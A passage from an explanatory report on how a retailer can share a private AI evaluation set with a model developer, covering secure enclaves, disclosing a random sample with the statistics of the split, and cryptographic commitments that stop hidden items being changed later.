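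The developer has to take such a description on faith, however. If the grader was faulty, or the retailer's staff misread the transcripts, the developer will work on a problem that does not exist. Cognition can write reliable comments because its engineers study models for a living, but few retailers employ anyone who does. A language model inside the enclave could draft the descriptions, and the retailer could remove anything confidential before releasing them. A person would still need to check the draft against some transcripts.

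An enclave might also let a developer train on the items without its staff reading them, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the same technology applies to training. The finished weights would contain what the model learned, possibly including some items word for word. They would leave the enclave when the developer put the model on sale, so this approach would not suit a retailer with secrets in its file.

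### Disclosing a sample and hiding the rest

The retailer can give the developer part of the set in full and keep the rest hidden. Test builders such as Pigott already divide their sets this way.

The best split between disclosed and hidden items depends on how rare the important rules are. Suppose four of the 400 items involve bundled goods. If the retailer discloses 100 items at random, there is a 69% chance that they include at least one of the four. If it discloses 200, the chance is 94%, and the hidden score is only slightly less precise. With a true pass rate of 80%, the standard error of that score rises from 2.3 points with 300 hidden items to 2.8 points with 200. For this set, disclosing half looks better than disclosing a quarter, if the contents are safe to share.

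A developer may suspect that the hidden items are worse than the disclosed ones, or that the retailer changes them to win an argument about a bad score. Rajore and colleagues describe how cryptographic commitments can settle this. A commitment works like a locked box holding an item. The retailer hands over all 400 boxes at the start, so it can't change the contents later, but the developer can't look inside without a key. The developer then picks boxes to open at random, and the retailer supplies their keys.

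If the developer opens 100 boxes and finds no faulty items, it can be fairly sure the rest are sound. If 20 of the 400 items were faulty, a random 100 would include none of them only about 0.3% of the time. This assumes the developer can recognise a faulty item, which it may be unable to do if the fault is an error about the retailer's own policy. An enclave can later check that the hidden items match the boxes, so the developer knows its model was tested on the set it sampled from.

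Because items are selected at random, the retailer cannot protect particular ones. Before it makes the commitments, it therefore has to remove anything it could never disclose. The fraud items would go into a separate set, which the retailer could run through an enclave or a cloud company and report only in general terms. The developer could not check that set, and might reasonably give it less weight than the rest.
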